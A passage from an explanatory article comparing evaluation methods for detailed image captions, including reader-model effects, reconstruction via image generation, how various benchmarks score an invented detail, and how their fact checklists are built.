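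The scores also depend heavily on the model that reads the captions. Gemini's captions scored 68.7 percent with Qwen3-32B as the reader, 43.3 with Qwen3-8B and 78.2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which probably guesses more often. The ranking of the three captioning models in this check didn't change. Scores from different readers aren't comparable, so *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses the same reader for all the captioning methods it compares on CaptionQA and four other sets of questions.

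### Redrawing the picture

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, add a step between the caption and the questions:

1. A captioning model describes the original image.
2. An image generator, Qwen-Image, draws a new picture from the caption.
3. A judge model performs tasks on the new picture, mostly answering questions written for the original.

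The tasks are meant to test only whether the new picture keeps the content that matters. Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel would also penalize harmless changes, such as a cat sitting a little further left.

Across ten existing test sets, the judge averaged 52.3 percent with the original images and 43.7 percent with pictures drawn from the best captions, which Qwen3-VL-32B wrote. With pictures drawn from the captions of Show and Tell, a much older model, it averaged 20.8 percent. With the best captions, the judge's score fell by less than five points on general questions about images, but by 20 points on tasks that involve reading text. Some of the larger drop may come from the image generator drawing text badly.

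A generator also has to fill every gap in the caption. If a caption mentions only a bicycle against a wall, the generator may happen to draw bricks, and the caption gets credit for a fact it omitted. Someone reading the caption could have chosen "Cannot answer", but the judge sees a complete picture and can't tell that part of it is a guess. Tang and colleagues point out that a simplified picture can even be easier for the judge than the original.

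They also state that nobody has measured how well these scores agree with detailed human ratings of captions, and call this the main validation still needed. Their other evidence is that newer and larger models tend to score higher, but many flawed metrics could show the same pattern. The best captioning model, the generator and the judges all come from the Qwen family, so shared tendencies may raise that model's score.

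Testing a caption this way takes a lot of computing, so there is also a smaller set of about 7,000 images with 15 questions each. It runs about ten times faster and gives broadly similar results, but the best and worst of the newer models score only about three points apart on it.

### What an invented detail costs

Suppose the model adds a nonexistent dog, asleep in the bakery doorway, to the bicycle caption. The table shows the percentage scores under five scoring rules for the caption as written, with its two errors removed, and with the dog added. The scores assume that the judges make no mistakes and that no question or checklist item mentions dogs.

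| Score | As written | Errors removed | Dog added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLC-Bench, positive questions | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| PerceptionRubrics, with the essential facts right | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| CaptionQA | 66 | 72 | 66 |
| CapProbe, overall accuracy | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| CCCaption, correctness | 78 | 100 | 70 |

Only the last score falls when the dog appears, because it checks the caption's claims instead of working from a list. The others let a model add unlisted guesses without penalty, and a guess that happens to match a listed fact can raise the score. DLC-Bench and CaptionQA do discourage wrong guesses about listed facts. DLC-Bench's negative questions and some PerceptionRubrics items also penalize particular inventions, but only ones that someone anticipated.

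### Where the facts come from

A person or model still has to choose which facts a checklist includes. In *CAPEval* (2026), a trained annotator writes a long description of each image, and other annotators break it into yes-or-no questions, giving 14,965 facts for 300 images. Every fact must be supported by both the image and the description, so the questions can't cover anything the writer overlooked, such as a sign beside a bicycle.

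PerceptionRubrics has the same limit, since its Must-Right items must appear in a caption that models drafted and people corrected. For DLC-Bench, models drafted the lists of properties, and people corrected them and added important properties the models had missed.

CapProbe starts from the image instead of a description. Programs divide each image into an average of 5.4 regions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes each one. Gemini and GPT-5.5 then write the questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the regions may miss important objects and that the questions may suit the captioning style of the models that wrote them. Gemini's first place on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than its lead of almost six points suggests.

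*CCCaption* uses four models to write the questions, which should reduce such favoritism, but its rule for keeping the questions varied can reject varied sets and accept repetitive ones. Tang and colleagues require the cosine similarities between all pairs of questions to have a variance of at least 0.1. Four questions on different topics, with a similarity of 0.2 for every pair, have a variance of 0 and fail. Two pairs of duplicates, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.2 otherwise, have a variance of 0.14 and pass. Tang and colleagues also collected non-overlapping questions from each model, which should limit the effect of this flaw.

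Auditing a sample of checklists, as one would audit references, would show how much they omit. If someone who hasn't seen the checklist for an image names 20 main facts about the image and the checklist contains only 12, it probably misses a good deal of what a reader would care about.

Checking a list takes a lot of work. CapProbe's annotators spent about 200 hours on 346 images, or about 35 minutes per image, while writing a long description for ImageInWords took about 13 minutes. People do this work only once, though. CaptionQA's reader, for example, can then grade a new model's captions in 25 minutes on a single GPU. Reconstruction avoids most of the human checking but needs a new picture for every caption.

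These methods deal better with inaccuracy than with the other two flaws in references, because reviewers can check one small fact against the image more easily than they can check a long text. The methods reduce omissions by asking about more details, but they can't detect details missing from the list.

How well a checklist detects a coarse description depends on how specific its facts are. For natural scenes, the PerceptionRubrics instructions for writing Must-Right items call for general terms, such as "dog" instead of "Golden Retriever", and for omitting most colors. A coarse caption can therefore pass these items, and only the Easy-Wrong items can expose it. Even a long list of specific facts may fit several similar photographs. To test whether a description distinguishes an image from the ones most like it, a builder could add questions whose answers differ between them, such as what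 is written on the sign behind the bicycle.
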